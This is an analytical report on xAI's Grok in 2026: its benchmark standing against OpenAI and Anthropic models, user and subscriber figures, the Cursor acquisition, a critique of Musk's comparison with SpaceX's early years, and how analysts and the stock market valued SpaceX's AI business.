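| June 7 | Grok 4.3 | 53 | 61 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 8 |
| July 17 | Grok 4.5 | 54 | about 60 (Claude Fable 5) | about 6 |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 2 |
| September | Grok 4.6 | 47 or lower | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | at least 6 |

Artificial Analysis changed its tests during this period, so scores can't be compared between rows, and gaps can be compared only roughly. The table also understates how much xAI narrowed the gap in early summer. On the version of the index that began in June, a single release cut Grok's gap with Opus 4.8 from 18 points to two.

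xAI managed this soon after losing about a quarter of its researchers, though some of them may have worked on V9 before they left.

### Why the gap reopened

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis made its index harder again. The six highest scores it listed for the new version ranged from 47 to 53, and none belonged to Grok 4.6.

The harder tests hurt Grok more than its rivals. Terminal-Bench measures whether a model can complete technical work by typing commands into a computer. In August Grok 4.6 scored 88 percent on version 2.1, about the same as the leading models. On version 4.0 the results spread out:

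| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.2% |

Grok's figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, which gives the same 17.2 percent for two unrelated tests, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, Grok 4.6 did less than half as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tied on the overall index a few weeks earlier. Part of the August near-tie therefore came from a test that had become too easy to separate the best models. Forkast (2026) pointed out at the time that Grok 4.6 matched its rivals overall but trailed on pure coding.

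Grok 4.6 came close to GPT-6 Astra on office work, scoring 66.7 percent against 68.5 percent on a test of 657 business tasks in areas such as finance, sales and support. Tasks earn partial credit, but any task in which the model breaks a rule scores zero, so Grok got through a lot of routine work without serious mistakes. That probably matters more to most businesses than performance on the hardest programming problems.

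Grok's price advantage had weakened too. In August, Grok 4.6 was among the models that gave the best score for their cost. By September, every model in that group came from OpenAI, Anthropic or two Chinese developers.

On the December version of the index, which followed further changes to the tests, Grok 4.6 scored 31, and the median for models in its price class was 43. By then, xAI had replaced Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7, which launched on September 21 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.7 would have to score 12 points higher than its predecessor to reach that median. Grok 4.6 had scored five points higher than Grok 4.5, on an easier version of the index.

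In August Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". It took nearly six weeks, and GPT-6 Astra came out in the meantime. Even if Grok 4.7 beat every model that existed when he predicted this, it faced stronger ones by the time developers could use it.

xAI has also slowed down. Musk said in June that it would release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 by five weeks and Grok 4.7 came almost six weeks after that. On November 10, seven weeks later again, Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Musk blamed the delay partly on a rewrite of the software that trains and runs the model, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited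 Rollout* (2026).

SpaceX told investors in May that it was already training Grok 5, but the model had not come out by early December. Grok 4.8 is therefore xAI's last realistic chance to catch up in 2026, as Musk predicted in March that it would. xAI nearly caught up for a few weeks in August, coming closer than most people would have expected from the scores in May.

### Users and subscribers

Test scores say little about whether people choose Grok. SpaceX's prospectus counted 117 million monthly users of Grok features and 1.9 million Grok subscribers.

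The larger figure overstates Grok's popularity, because many of those features are inside X. Someone who opens X to read the news and asks Grok to explain a post can count as a Grok user without ever choosing it over ChatGPT or Claude. ChatGPT was still far ahead: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used it every week, nearly seven times SpaceX's monthly figure for Grok. The true ratio was larger, since a monthly count includes people who use Grok only once or twice.

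Subscribers are a better measure because they have decided to pay. The 1.9 million subscribers amounted to about one for every 62 monthly users. At $30 a month, the price Scientific American gave for the regular version in 2025, they would pay SpaceX $57 million a month, less than a twentieth of the rent Anthropic agreed in May to pay. This estimate is rough because some subscribers pay $300 for the most expensive version and others get discounts.

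The biggest change since then is Grok Bot, an AI agent that SpaceX launched in August. It can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on October 20 that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Businesses were the fastest-growing group. Unlike the 117 million, this count doesn't include people just because they scrolled through X. But some of the 800,000 were probably Grok subscribers already, so SpaceX can't simply add them to the 1.9 million.

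On November 1, after a user complained that his allowance had run out four days early, Musk answered that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". A chatbot answers one question at a time, while an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a single job, and each step uses computing power. Customers who pay a fixed price can therefore cost SpaceX more the more they use the product. SpaceX may have attracted customers by offering more computing power than they were paying for, which would explain both Shotwell's growth figures and Musk's complaint. If it now raises prices or tightens the limits, some customers will leave.

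Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's agent, Muse, was also expensive to run. Muse had drawn 10 million users in about six weeks, though many of them may not pay. SpaceX can afford Grok's costs for now, since its AI segment made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, largely because it rents data center capacity to customers. Musk said he aimed to divide computing capacity equally between those customers and SpaceX's own AI products, but that Grok Bot might end up using most of it.

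### Programmers and the $60 billion purchase

In the spring of 2026 xAI was struggling to persuade even Musk's own engineers to use Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) quoted unnamed people who said that some at SpaceX were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were better, and that some at xAI wrote code with Claude. The article didn't say how common this was. But these employees could use Grok freely and had reason to please its owner. If they preferred rival tools, outside companies had even less reason to buy Grok, and SpaceX's accounts suggest that few did, since sales to developers barely grew in 2025.

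The gamble in Bloomberg's headline was an agreement that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. xAI benefited before the purchase went through by training Grok 4.5 on Cursor's data in early summer. In July, Grok 4.5 running in xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, matched GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's tool on Artificial Analysis's coding test, and it used far fewer tokens than Fable 5. SpaceX took up the option and completed the purchase in August.

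SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build on November 30, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The new product combines Cursor's editor with xAI's older tool, which was also called Grok Build. Both now run on Cursor's harness, the software that lets a model open files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, so xAI has replaced its own harness with Cursor's.

Cursor's new name, Grok Build, makes it harder to tell how many programmers use Grok. Customers can still choose models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX has an obvious reason to keep those models, because customers who came for Claude might leave without it. But a programmer who continues to use only Claude will now appear to be a Grok customer. As with X, SpaceX bought a product that already had a large audience and put Grok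 inside it. To judge whether Grok itself has caught on, we would need to know how much of their work Grok Build's users give to it, since the number of users only measures how well SpaceX sells coding tools.

Grok's reputation has probably also held back sales to businesses. In early 2026 people used Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of women and children without their consent and shared the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced more than 3 million such images in 11 days, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The EU opened a privacy investigation. No published figure shows how many customers xAI lost as a result, and the engineers in Bloomberg's report complained about Grok's quality, not its safety. But a company choosing an AI model for its staff has to consider what the model might do on the company's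 behalf. xAI made that harder to judge by releasing both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's tests and known risks.

OpenAI can make Grok Build less attractive. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it would cut off the tool's access to its models on November 12. It has since extended access without giving a new cutoff date.

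## Are SpaceX's early years a fair comparison?

Musk's account of SpaceX's early years is mostly accurate, though he exaggerated how far people had given up on the company. Those years are a weak guide to Grok's future because SpaceX spent far less than xAI, faced slower rivals and had a customer, NASA, that paid it for years before its rockets were ready. The comparison suits xAI's data centers better than its models.

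### What SpaceX had done after three years and after six

Musk founded SpaceX in March 2002, and xAI began operating 21 years later, in March 2023, so their histories are easy to compare year by year.

| Date | SpaceX | xAI reaches the same age |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Has an Air Force contract but has never launched a rocket | May 2026 |
| March 2006 | First launch of Falcon 1, a small rocket, fails | March 2027 |
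| August 2006 | NASA agrees to pay up to $278 million toward a larger rocket and a cargo capsule | August 2027 |
| March 2007 | Second launch fails | March 2028 |
| August 2, 2008 | Third launch fails | August 2029 |
| September 28, 2008 | Fourth launch reaches orbit | September 2029 |
| December 2008 | NASA orders 12 cargo flights for about $1.6 billion | December 2029 |

Musk asked critics to look again in May 2029. When SpaceX was as old as xAI will be then, it had had two failed launches and was about to have a third. On the same timetable, xAI would still look like a failure at Musk's deadline and would succeed four months later. He surely didn't mean the comparison that literally, but SpaceX's history gives little basis for choosing three years.

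Musk's claim that SpaceX had achieved "nothing of note" after three years is fair if he meant launches. In May 2005, FlightGlobal reported that the US Air Force had awarded SpaceX a contract worth up to $100 million over five years, with each launch to be ordered separately. The company was about to test-fire Falcon 1 on the ground and planned to launch it that autumn, but the launch slipped to the following March. Many three-year-old companies would still consider it notable to win such a contract with a rocket that had never flown.

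His other claim, that people had written SpaceX off after six years, is only partly true. There was plenty of doubt. SpaceX gave a lavish party each year at a small-satellite conference in Utah, and the 2008 conference began just over a week after the third failure. According to The Space Review's *Looking (far) ahead*, guests wondered whether the party, or even the company, would be there the next year. Scientific American's *Solar sail and ashes of Star Trek's "Scotty" lost* opened with "More bad news for Elon Musk".

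But the organizations with money at stake had not given up. NASA made SpaceX its first choice for the 2006 award five months after the first Falcon 1 crashed, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), an official NASA history. After the third failure, a NASA spokeswoman told Satellite Today (2008) that the agency had no active plans to repeat the two satellite missions it had just lost but would be interested in trying again, with SpaceX or another company. SpaceDev, which had also lost a satellite on that flight, said it still supported SpaceX.

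Two days after the third failure, SpaceX also announced a $20 million investment from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm run by Musk's former colleagues at PayPal. Musk wrote to employees on the night of the launch that he had accepted the money as a precaution in case the flight didn't reach orbit (Brian Berger, 2008, *PayPal Co-Founders Invest $20 Million in SpaceX*). Founders Fund had therefore agreed to invest when SpaceX had failed twice, which was less brave than the timing of the announcement suggests.

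Musk has given two versions of how close SpaceX came to collapse. In August 2008 he told a conference that the $20 million was "just basically to top off the war chest". He said he liked to keep enough money for three more launches and would raise more if the fourth failed. In August 2026, according to Teslarati, he wrote, "If the 4th launch had failed, SpaceX would not exist."

The later version is more believable. In 2008 Musk had good reason to sound relaxed, because he was trying to reassure customers. *Liftoff*, The Space Review's review of Eric Berger's 2021 history of SpaceX's early years, describes the company's funding as nearly gone after the third failure. Gwynne Shotwell, who sold SpaceX's launches at the time and is now its president, later told NASA's historians that she had been focused on "keeping the company alive, keeping people paid".

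Musk's 2026 remark was part of another exchange with Diamandis, who had urged people not to fear failure. Musk reminded him that Diamandis had once tried to talk him out of starting SpaceX, according to Benzinga (2026). Musk's promise in May to "never give up" also echoed the earlier crisis. In an undated statement on QuoteWise, a collection of quotations, he says that Falcon 1's fourth flight is almost ready and adds, "I will never give up and I mean never." The mention of the fourth flight suggests the statement is from August 2008.

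### Is xAI half Anthropic's age?

Musk claimed that xAI was half Anthropic's age and a quarter of OpenAI's, which rounds the ages in xAI's favor. In May 2026 xAI was about 3.2 years old, Anthropic about 5.3 and OpenAI about 10.5, so xAI was about three-fifths of Anthropic's age and three-tenths of OpenAI's. If he was counting from xAI's public announcement in July 2023, the fractions are 54 percent and 27 percent, and his figures are reasonable approximations for a social media post.

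The more serious problem is that age explains little about who leads in AI. Anthropic is half as old as OpenAI and had the higher-ranked model when Musk's three years began. In spring 2024, when Anthropic was as old as xAI is now, its Claude 3 Opus was already competing with OpenAI's best model. Musk could fairly cite Anthropic as proof that a late starter can overtake an older company.

A late start also has advantages. By 2023 other laboratories had shown that very large language models worked and had trained many of the people who knew how to build them. xAI hired several of those people as co-founders. SpaceX also benefited from earlier work, since engineers had been putting satellites into orbit since 1957.

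### How much SpaceX spent

In early 2011, Shotwell wrote to SpaceNews that SpaceX had spent less than $800 million since 2002. That paid for developing Falcon 1, the much larger Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule, as well as for three launch sites and seven launches. SpaceX's AI segment lost the same amount every 46 days in 2025. Even after adjusting for inflation, SpaceX's total spending in its first eight years was less than a quarter of the AI segment's operating loss that year.

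The sums were smaller still when Falcon 1 reached orbit. Musk had put in $100 million of his own money, according to VentureBeat, and Founders Fund had added its $20 million. NASA had paid SpaceX $199 million by the end of September 2008, according to GAO's *NASA* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. Together that is $319 million, a twentieth of the AI segment's 2025 loss. Other customers also paid SpaceX, but Falcon 1 was a cheap rocket with few flights to sell.

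xAI can't be faulted just for spending more than SpaceX did in its early years. It has to buy chips in the same market as OpenAI and Google, and a small, cheap attempt at a frontier model would probably fail. But giving SpaceX three more years in 2005 risked only a small part of Musk's fortune and some capped government payments, while three more years of Grok could cost SpaceX's shareholders tens of billions of dollars.

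SpaceX may not have been losing money at the time of its third failure. In 2011 socalTECH reported an email in which Musk said SpaceX had been profitable since 2007. NASA's payments make that plausible, even though the company hadn't yet reached orbit. SpaceX met six NASA targets on time in 2007, worth $110.7 million, and it had fewer than 100 employees when NASA chose it the year before. A company can be profitable for a year on such payments and still run short of cash the next, so Musk's email doesn't contradict the accounts of near-collapse. But if he was right, SpaceX's finances in its worst years were very different from xAI's in 2025.

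### The customer that waited

NASA needed what SpaceX was trying to build. It planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010, and GAO calculated that the International Space Station would then fall 40 metric tons short of the supplies it needed through 2015. NASA therefore paid companies to develop new cargo vehicles. It made a fixed payment each time a company met an agreed target. The early targets were mostly design reviews and proof that the company could raise its share of the money.

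The payments were all for Falcon 9 and Dragon. They continued despite Falcon 1's failures because SpaceX kept meeting its targets for Falcon 9. According to GAO, it met the first 14 on time.

The later targets required working hardware, and SpaceX began to miss them. It had agreed to finish its demonstration flights by September 2009 but finished in May 2012. Hackler reports that SpaceX feared NASA would end the agreement. NASA decided to continue as long as SpaceX was making technical progress, and program manager Alan Lindenmoyer said new rockets typically arrived at least 27 months late. *NASA's Commercial Cargo Providers* (2011), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, put NASA's total spending on commercial cargo at more than $1.25 billion, before any company had demonstrated a delivery to the station.

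NASA's $1.6 billion order in December 2008 was also a bet, because SpaceX had reached orbit only once, with a rocket too small to carry cargo to the space station. When NASA's Bill Gerstenmaier announced the order, he said, "We really need these guys to deliver," according to *NASA Taps SpaceX, Orbital Sciences to Haul Cargo to Space Station*. Shotwell later said that without NASA's support SpaceX would probably have been "limping along".

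Grok has no known customer like the NASA of SpaceX's early years. Anthropic pays SpaceX far more than NASA did then, but it pays for data centers, which it uses to run a rival to Grok. If xAI stopped work on Grok, Anthropic would lose nothing. SpaceX's shareholders are closer to NASA's position, because they are funding Grok before it can cover its own costs. But NASA had few other ways to supply its station, whereas a company that wants an AI model can already buy several good ones.

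### Getting to orbit and staying ahead

Falcon 1's fourth flight showed within minutes that SpaceX could reach orbit. No rival could make that goal harder, because the altitude and speed needed to reach orbit don't change from year to year. SpaceX could therefore take six and a half years to get there and lose only time and money.

SpaceX also knew why each of its first three flights had failed. Discover's *Internet Millionaire's Privately Funded Rocket Reaches Orbit* lists a fuel leak on the first, an engine that shut off too early on the second and a collision between the rocket's two stages on the third. A new version of the engine had kept pushing briefly after it shut down, so the lower stage ran into the upper one. The fix was to wait slightly longer before separating them. According to New York Journal of Books' *Liftoff*, changing one number in the software would have prevented the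 failure. SpaceX tried again eight weeks later and reached orbit.

xAI's trouble in early 2026 was much less specific, and no single correction would have put Grok ahead of Claude. SpaceX failed three times and then succeeded for good. xAI took the lead with Grok 4 and then lost it, and the same could happen after any future success.

SpaceX's competitors moved slowly. Hackler quotes NASA planning documents from 2002 that described American commercial rockets as "based largely on decades-old technology". Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the main sellers of large launches to the US military. SpaceX broke their monopoly in April 2016 with an $83 million order to launch a GPS satellite, as Reuters' *SpaceX Breaks Boeing-Lockheed Monopoly On Military Space Launches* (2016) reported. Musk had founded the company 14 years earlier, and neither competitor had made its rockets obsolete in that time.

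If a lab took 14 years to catch up with today's AI leaders, those companies would be very different by then. SpaceX delivered its last NASA demonstration more than two and a half years late and still kept NASA as a customer. Grok 4.7 was only about two weeks late, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then. In July 2026, Musk conceded that Anthropic was ahead and said of his earlier view, "I was clearly wrong" (Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

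### Who remembered the failures

Several people who worked at SpaceX through Falcon 1's failures stayed to build its successors. Hans Koenigsmann, who had led guidance and control, called the first failure "heartbreaking" and said the team "learned a lot of things we did wrong". A history NASA published in 2014 listed him as a SpaceX vice president, along with Tim Buzza, who ran launches and testing. Shotwell was still president in October 2026.

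SpaceX's second launch failed because liquid oxygen sloshed in the upper stage. Engineers had discussed that danger beforehand but ranked it only eleventh among the risks to the rocket's electronics. Musk has asked for the top eleven risks before every launch since. Brian Bjelde, an early employee, was still describing the lesson when Eric Berger wrote his book more than a decade later.

Some early engineers left SpaceX for other rocket companies, including Chris Thompson, who went on to lead the development of launch systems at Astra. But SpaceX kept enough of them to learn from its mistakes, while xAI has lost all of Musk's co-founders and so has fewer people who remember what went wrong.

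### Where the comparison helps Musk

Musk himself is the best argument for the comparison. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought SpaceX and Tesla would probably have failed without Musk. "Who wants to invest in a company when the rockets keep blowing up?" Andreessen asked. Musk kept funding SpaceX in 2008, during a recession, while Tesla was also running out of money. Many founders would have closed one company to save the other. That record makes it easy to believe Musk when he says he won't give up on Grok.

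Musk can also afford many more attempts than he could in 2008. SpaceX then had enough money for one more launch, by his later account, and had just raised $20 million. In June 2026 it raised more than 4,000 times as much. xAI released three models between July and September, and any disappointing one hurt its reputation but didn't threaten its survival. Musk's comparison understates xAI's strength in this respect, because a single leaking fuel line could have put the early SpaceX out of business.

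xAI was also further along at three than SpaceX had been. It had a product with paying customers, while SpaceX had a rocket on a test stand. Grok also came close to the best models that August, whereas SpaceX needed many more years to rival the leading rocket companies.

The companies are most alike in building quickly and cheaply. SpaceX developed Falcon 9 in four years and seven months for just over $300 million, according to Shotwell. It used ordinary commercial parts where it could, including an Ethernet connection between Falcon 1's computers, and made more of its own parts when suppliers charged too much. Harvard Business School credits it with cutting the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 18 and winning 30 percent of the commercial launch market within a decade. xAI built Colossus with similar speed.

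But this skill helps SpaceX's rental business more directly than it helps Grok. A data center that opens a year early can earn an extra year of rent from any customer, while Grok needs good researchers and training methods as well as chips. Diamandis had told Musk to rely on hardware, and SpaceX's history supports that advice better than it supports Musk's reply.

### The companies that didn't recover

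People remember SpaceX's bad years because good ones followed. Companies that had equally bad years and then closed are mostly forgotten, which makes early failure look like a normal step toward success. This mistake is called survivorship bias, a form of selection bias.

Suppose 100 companies attempt something very hard and 10 succeed. Suppose also that 8 of those 10 had a terrible third year, as did 81 of the 90 that failed. In year three, 89 companies would be in trouble, and 8 of them, or about 9 percent, would go on to succeed. Since 10 percent of the whole group succeeded, a terrible third year would be, if anything, a slightly bad sign. But someone who later interviewed only the successful companies would find that 80 percent of them had a terrible third year.

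The NASA program that saved SpaceX allows a small comparison with other companies. In August 2006, NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, another young rocket company, over four other finalists, according to *SpaceX, Rocketplane Kistler Win NASA COTS Competition*. NASA offered Rocketplane Kistler $207 million, but the company couldn't raise enough private money, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying it $32.1 million. Five more companies signed agreements that gave them NASA's help but no funding. GAO found that by June 2009, all five had dropped out or made little progress.

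That makes one success among the seven. The count leaves out Orbital Sciences, an older company that NASA brought in to replace Rocketplane Kistler and that reached the station. Other rocket companies had failed before the program began. One was Beal Aerospace, whose founder, the banker Andrew Beal, had also funded it largely from his own fortune. SpaceX tests its engines at a Texas site it bought from the company.

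The one-in-seven success rate is not a good forecast for xAI, because the group is tiny and a lack of outside investment, a problem xAI has never had, was a large part of what stopped the other six. Still, a skeptic in 2007 who expected every new rocket company in the program to fail would have been right about six of the seven.

Musk can reply that he isn't a random founder, and that Tesla recovered from a similar crisis. The recoveries of SpaceX and Tesla are better evidence than SpaceX's alone, but they are still the cases people choose to retell. His record also includes X, which took in $1.8 billion from advertising in 2025, less than half of Twitter's advertising revenue in 2021, the year before he bought it.

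## How did investors and commentators receive the defense?

Few people responded to Musk's posts directly. Analysts and journalists said much more about SpaceX's prospectus, and several well-known valuations of the company were far below its offer price, mainly because of AI. Investors still bought the shares at $135 each. The price then rose by two-thirds, fell by more than half from its peak, and was about $131 on December 4, 2026. We can't learn much about Grok from these movements, because investors in SpaceX's AI business were betting mostly on data centers.

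### Reactions to the posts

Diamandis doesn't seem to have answered Musk publicly. On June 11 he posted a clip from a new interview with Musk. *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported parts of the interview about robots and wealth, but none about Grok.

Press coverage contained little opinion about what Musk had written. The American Bazaar wrote, without naming anyone, that supporters praised Grok's coding, while critics thought it lagged in reasoning and in winning business customers. The praise for coding is surprising because Musk himself had conceded in March that xAI's coding tools couldn't compete.

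International Business Times UK soon turned to a possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla, and the two investors it named were discussing the merger. One of them, Ross Gerber of the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, had said earlier that a merged company could borrow more easily to compete with Google in AI.

The fullest response came from the friendly video show that FindTube transcribed. Its guest, an investor and entrepreneur whose name the transcript spells Joe Bacti, said Grok was "totally behind" Anthropic and that he had kept quiet about it because he feared Musk's fans. He agreed with Diamandis that SpaceX didn't need the best model, but thought xAI would catch up much sooner than Musk had suggested.

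He argued that Anthropic's real advantage was the harness around its models, and that Cursor was very good at building one. Cursor had come close to the leading coding tools while using Kimi, a Chinese model he considered clearly weaker than theirs. He reasoned that it would do better with Grok and xAI's chips, and it already had customers throughout the Fortune 500. He guessed that xAI would reach Anthropic's current level within three months, by which time Anthropic would have moved ahead again.

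Musk was nearly right. In July, Grok 4.5 came within two points of the model Anthropic had released two days after his posts, but by then Anthropic had a better one.

PitchBook had reached the opposite conclusion about the same Cursor agreement. Its *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) called the deal an admission that xAI was behind, and said xAI was absorbing enormous amounts of capital with "no clear path to competitive parity" with the leading labs. Both sides agreed that xAI needed help but disagreed about whether $60 billion was a sensible price for it.

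### A $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX told investors that its total addressable market, the sales it could make if it won every possible customer, was $28.5 trillion. AI accounted for $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent, and most of that was software for businesses, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Rockets, Starlink and mobile service made up the other $2 trillion.

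The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about $1 for every $8,300 of that market. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, found SpaceX's figures for rockets and satellite internet plausible. But he thought the AI figure would require AI to replace almost the entire workforce, Oninvest reported. Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Fortune (2026) that he hoped most investors had given SpaceX's AI projection no weight.

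The day after SpaceX published the prospectus, Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* argued that the share sale depended more on future growth and "investor servility to Musk" than on the existing business. It pointed out that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue than SpaceX. The AI segment, including X, earned about a third less in the first quarter of 2026 than Twitter alone did in the quarter before Musk bought it.

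Morningstar, an investment research firm that owns PitchBook, found that AI terms made up 47 percent of the document's segment-specific language and that seven of the twelve growth strategies involved AI. Yet AI supplied only 6.7 percent of revenue when Morningstar excluded advertising on X.

Even the 6.7 percent figure overstates Grok's contribution, because it includes X's own subscriptions. Bloomberg's leaked figures suggest that Grok brought in less than 2 percent of SpaceX's sales.

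SpaceX itself offered the favorable view, that the losses were the cost of building early. Axios and Morningstar gave this view some credit. Axios counted Anthropic's rent among the "green shoots" in the filing, and Morningstar called Anthropic's contract part of the strongest evidence that SpaceX's AI plans had commercial substance. The host of the video compared SpaceX with Amazon, which he said built data centers for its own busiest weeks and then rented out the spare capacity. His guest thought the idea was obvious and that Musk's real advantage was building faster than anyone else.

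This case for the losses applies to spending on buildings and chips, but research spending pays off only if people buy Grok or the technology improves something else SpaceX sells. A reader could therefore accept the optimists' case for data centers and still doubt that SpaceX should develop its own model.

### What analysts thought the AI business was worth

Morningstar valued the AI segment separately. *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) valued SpaceX at $63 a share, less than half the offer price. Morningstar's analysts estimated the cash each business would produce over many years and discounted it, because money that arrives later is worth less today. Rockets and Starlink accounted for $40 a share, AI for $16.50, and existing cash plus proceeds from the share sale, minus debt, for $6.

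The AI figure is an average of three possible futures, weighted by how likely the analysts thought each one was.

| What happens to data centers in orbit | Probability | Value of the AI business | Value of one SpaceX share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They provide a fifth of AI computing capacity by 2040 | 7% | $1,370 billion | $154 |
| They work, but provide only about 4% | 50% | $284 billion | $70 |
| They fail, and SpaceX gives up around 2028 | 43% | −$82 billion | $41 |
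| **Weighted average** | | **$203 billion** | **$63** |

To justify $135 a share, an investor would have to give the best outcome a 77 percent chance and rule out failure.

None of these outcomes depends on Grok's ranking. Data centers in orbit bring in $225 billion of about $253 billion in 2035 AI revenue in the best case, and $47 billion of $75 billion in the middle case. Both cases leave about $28 billion for everything else, including Grok, X and data centers on the ground. So even an analyst who values AI separately is mostly valuing computing capacity, as Diamandis had advised Musk to do.

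The other estimates differ enormously:

| Date | Basis | SpaceX as a whole | AI business |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | SpaceX's purchase of xAI | $1.25 trillion | $250 billion |
| Early June | Morningstar's first estimate | $780 billion | $170 billion |
| June 8 | Morningstar's revised estimate | about $830 billion | $203 billion |
| Mid-June | Snyder's estimate of what the market price implied | $2 trillion | about $1.4 trillion |

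Quartz (2026) reported Morningstar's first estimate and its warning that the AI division might destroy value. By both of Morningstar's estimates, the AI business was worth less in June than SpaceX had paid for it four months earlier.

Snyder estimated that xAI accounted for 71 percent of SpaceX's valuation. He said that even assuming "almost comical growth for AI", he could only get close to $2 trillion. Morningstar's figures imply a similar share. If everything except AI is worth $46 a share, a buyer at $135 was paying $89, or 66 percent of the price, for AI and for Musk's more distant plans, such as a city on Mars.

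In *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, Damodaran updated an earlier estimate that he had based on scraps of unofficial data. He valued SpaceX at roughly $1.3 trillion, below the $1.77 trillion it was seeking. The AI segment was the biggest reason for the gap, according to Herald Business' *Gap stems from AI unit valuation*. Damodaran cautioned, however, that his lower figure didn't mean the shares would do badly.

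Damodaran also worried that Musk's rivalry with Sam Altman of OpenAI might turn into a fight that SpaceX's shareholders would pay for (Malik, 2026, *Musk-Altman Rivalry Could Become A 'UFC Match' Funded By Shareholders*). Musk had offered "I will never give up" as reassurance, but an investor who shares Damodaran's concern would read it as a warning that Musk might keep spending on Grok long after doing so stopped making sense.

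All three of Morningstar's scenarios assumed AI revenue of $15.7 billion in 2026, which now looks too low. The segment had revenue of $10.9 billion in the first nine months, so if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $18.5 billion. Some of the difference comes from Cursor, which SpaceX hadn't yet bought when Morningstar made the forecast. After that deal, Morningstar cut its estimate by a dollar, to $62 a share, but raised its best case from $154 to $169.

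### The share sale and the price since

SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12 at $150, 11 percent above the offer price.

| 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $135 offer |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, first trade | $150.00 | +11% |
| Peak | $225.64 | +67% |
| June 23, low at the opening | $147.11 | +9% |
| July 15 | $134.00 | −1% |
| August 4, just before the first results | $125.33 | −7% |
| August 5, the day after | $115.27 | −15% |
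| October 28, eight days after the next results | $145.23 | +8% |
| November 27 | $127.44 | −6% |
| December 4, during trading | $131.29 | −3% |

Combs (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* that by June 23 SpaceX shares had given up their gains since the first day. They fell below the offer price for the first time on July 15. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributed this to investors taking profits, doubts about the valuation, and worries about SpaceX's debt and higher interest rates.

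SpaceX's shares fell again after its first quarterly results in August, even though revenue beat forecasts. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) attributed the drop to the company's $18 billion of capital expenditure. David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, said in CBS News' *Why SpaceX stock is falling despite strong revenue growth* that the market was beginning to suspect that huge spending on AI "might not work out for every firm".

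The 8 percent drop only returned the shares to about their August 3 price. 凤凰网科技 reported that they had gained $10.80 on the day of the results, before SpaceX published them.

In October, SpaceX shares rose more than 8 percent in late trading after the third-quarter results. Wheatley (2026) credited the AI business in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. The figures Gerut reported fit that explanation, since AI revenue was 17 percent higher than analysts expected, while Starlink added only 1.6 million subscribers instead of the predicted 2.3 million.

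This jump didn't last either. That day, Gerut wrote that one share for each of America's 72 million children would be worth $10.5 billion, which implies a price of about $146. Eight days later the price was $145.23, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

### Why the share price is not a vote on xAI

Investors could not buy xAI alone, because each SpaceX share also included the leading rocket company and Starlink, which was already profitable. Cambridge Judge Business School described the valuation as a bet on Starlink, reusable Starship rockets and computing in orbit. An investor who thought Grok was hopeless could still have bought SpaceX shares for any of those three reasons.

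Investors who bought at $135 probably expected a lot from AI, since Snyder's and Morningstar's figures both suggest that it made up about two-thirds of the price. But they could have expected the income to come from rent, which probably supplied most of the AI revenue that pleased investors in October.

The share price also moved in the opposite direction to Grok's test scores. On August 12, Grok 4.6 came within two points of the best model. Three weeks later, *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* (Holloway, 2026) reported a fall that must have put the shares below $113. By late October, Grok had fallen well behind on harder tests, but the shares were back at $145. Many other things affected the price in those months, so this doesn't prove that investors ignored Grok, but it does make it hard to argue that they were trading on the model's quality.

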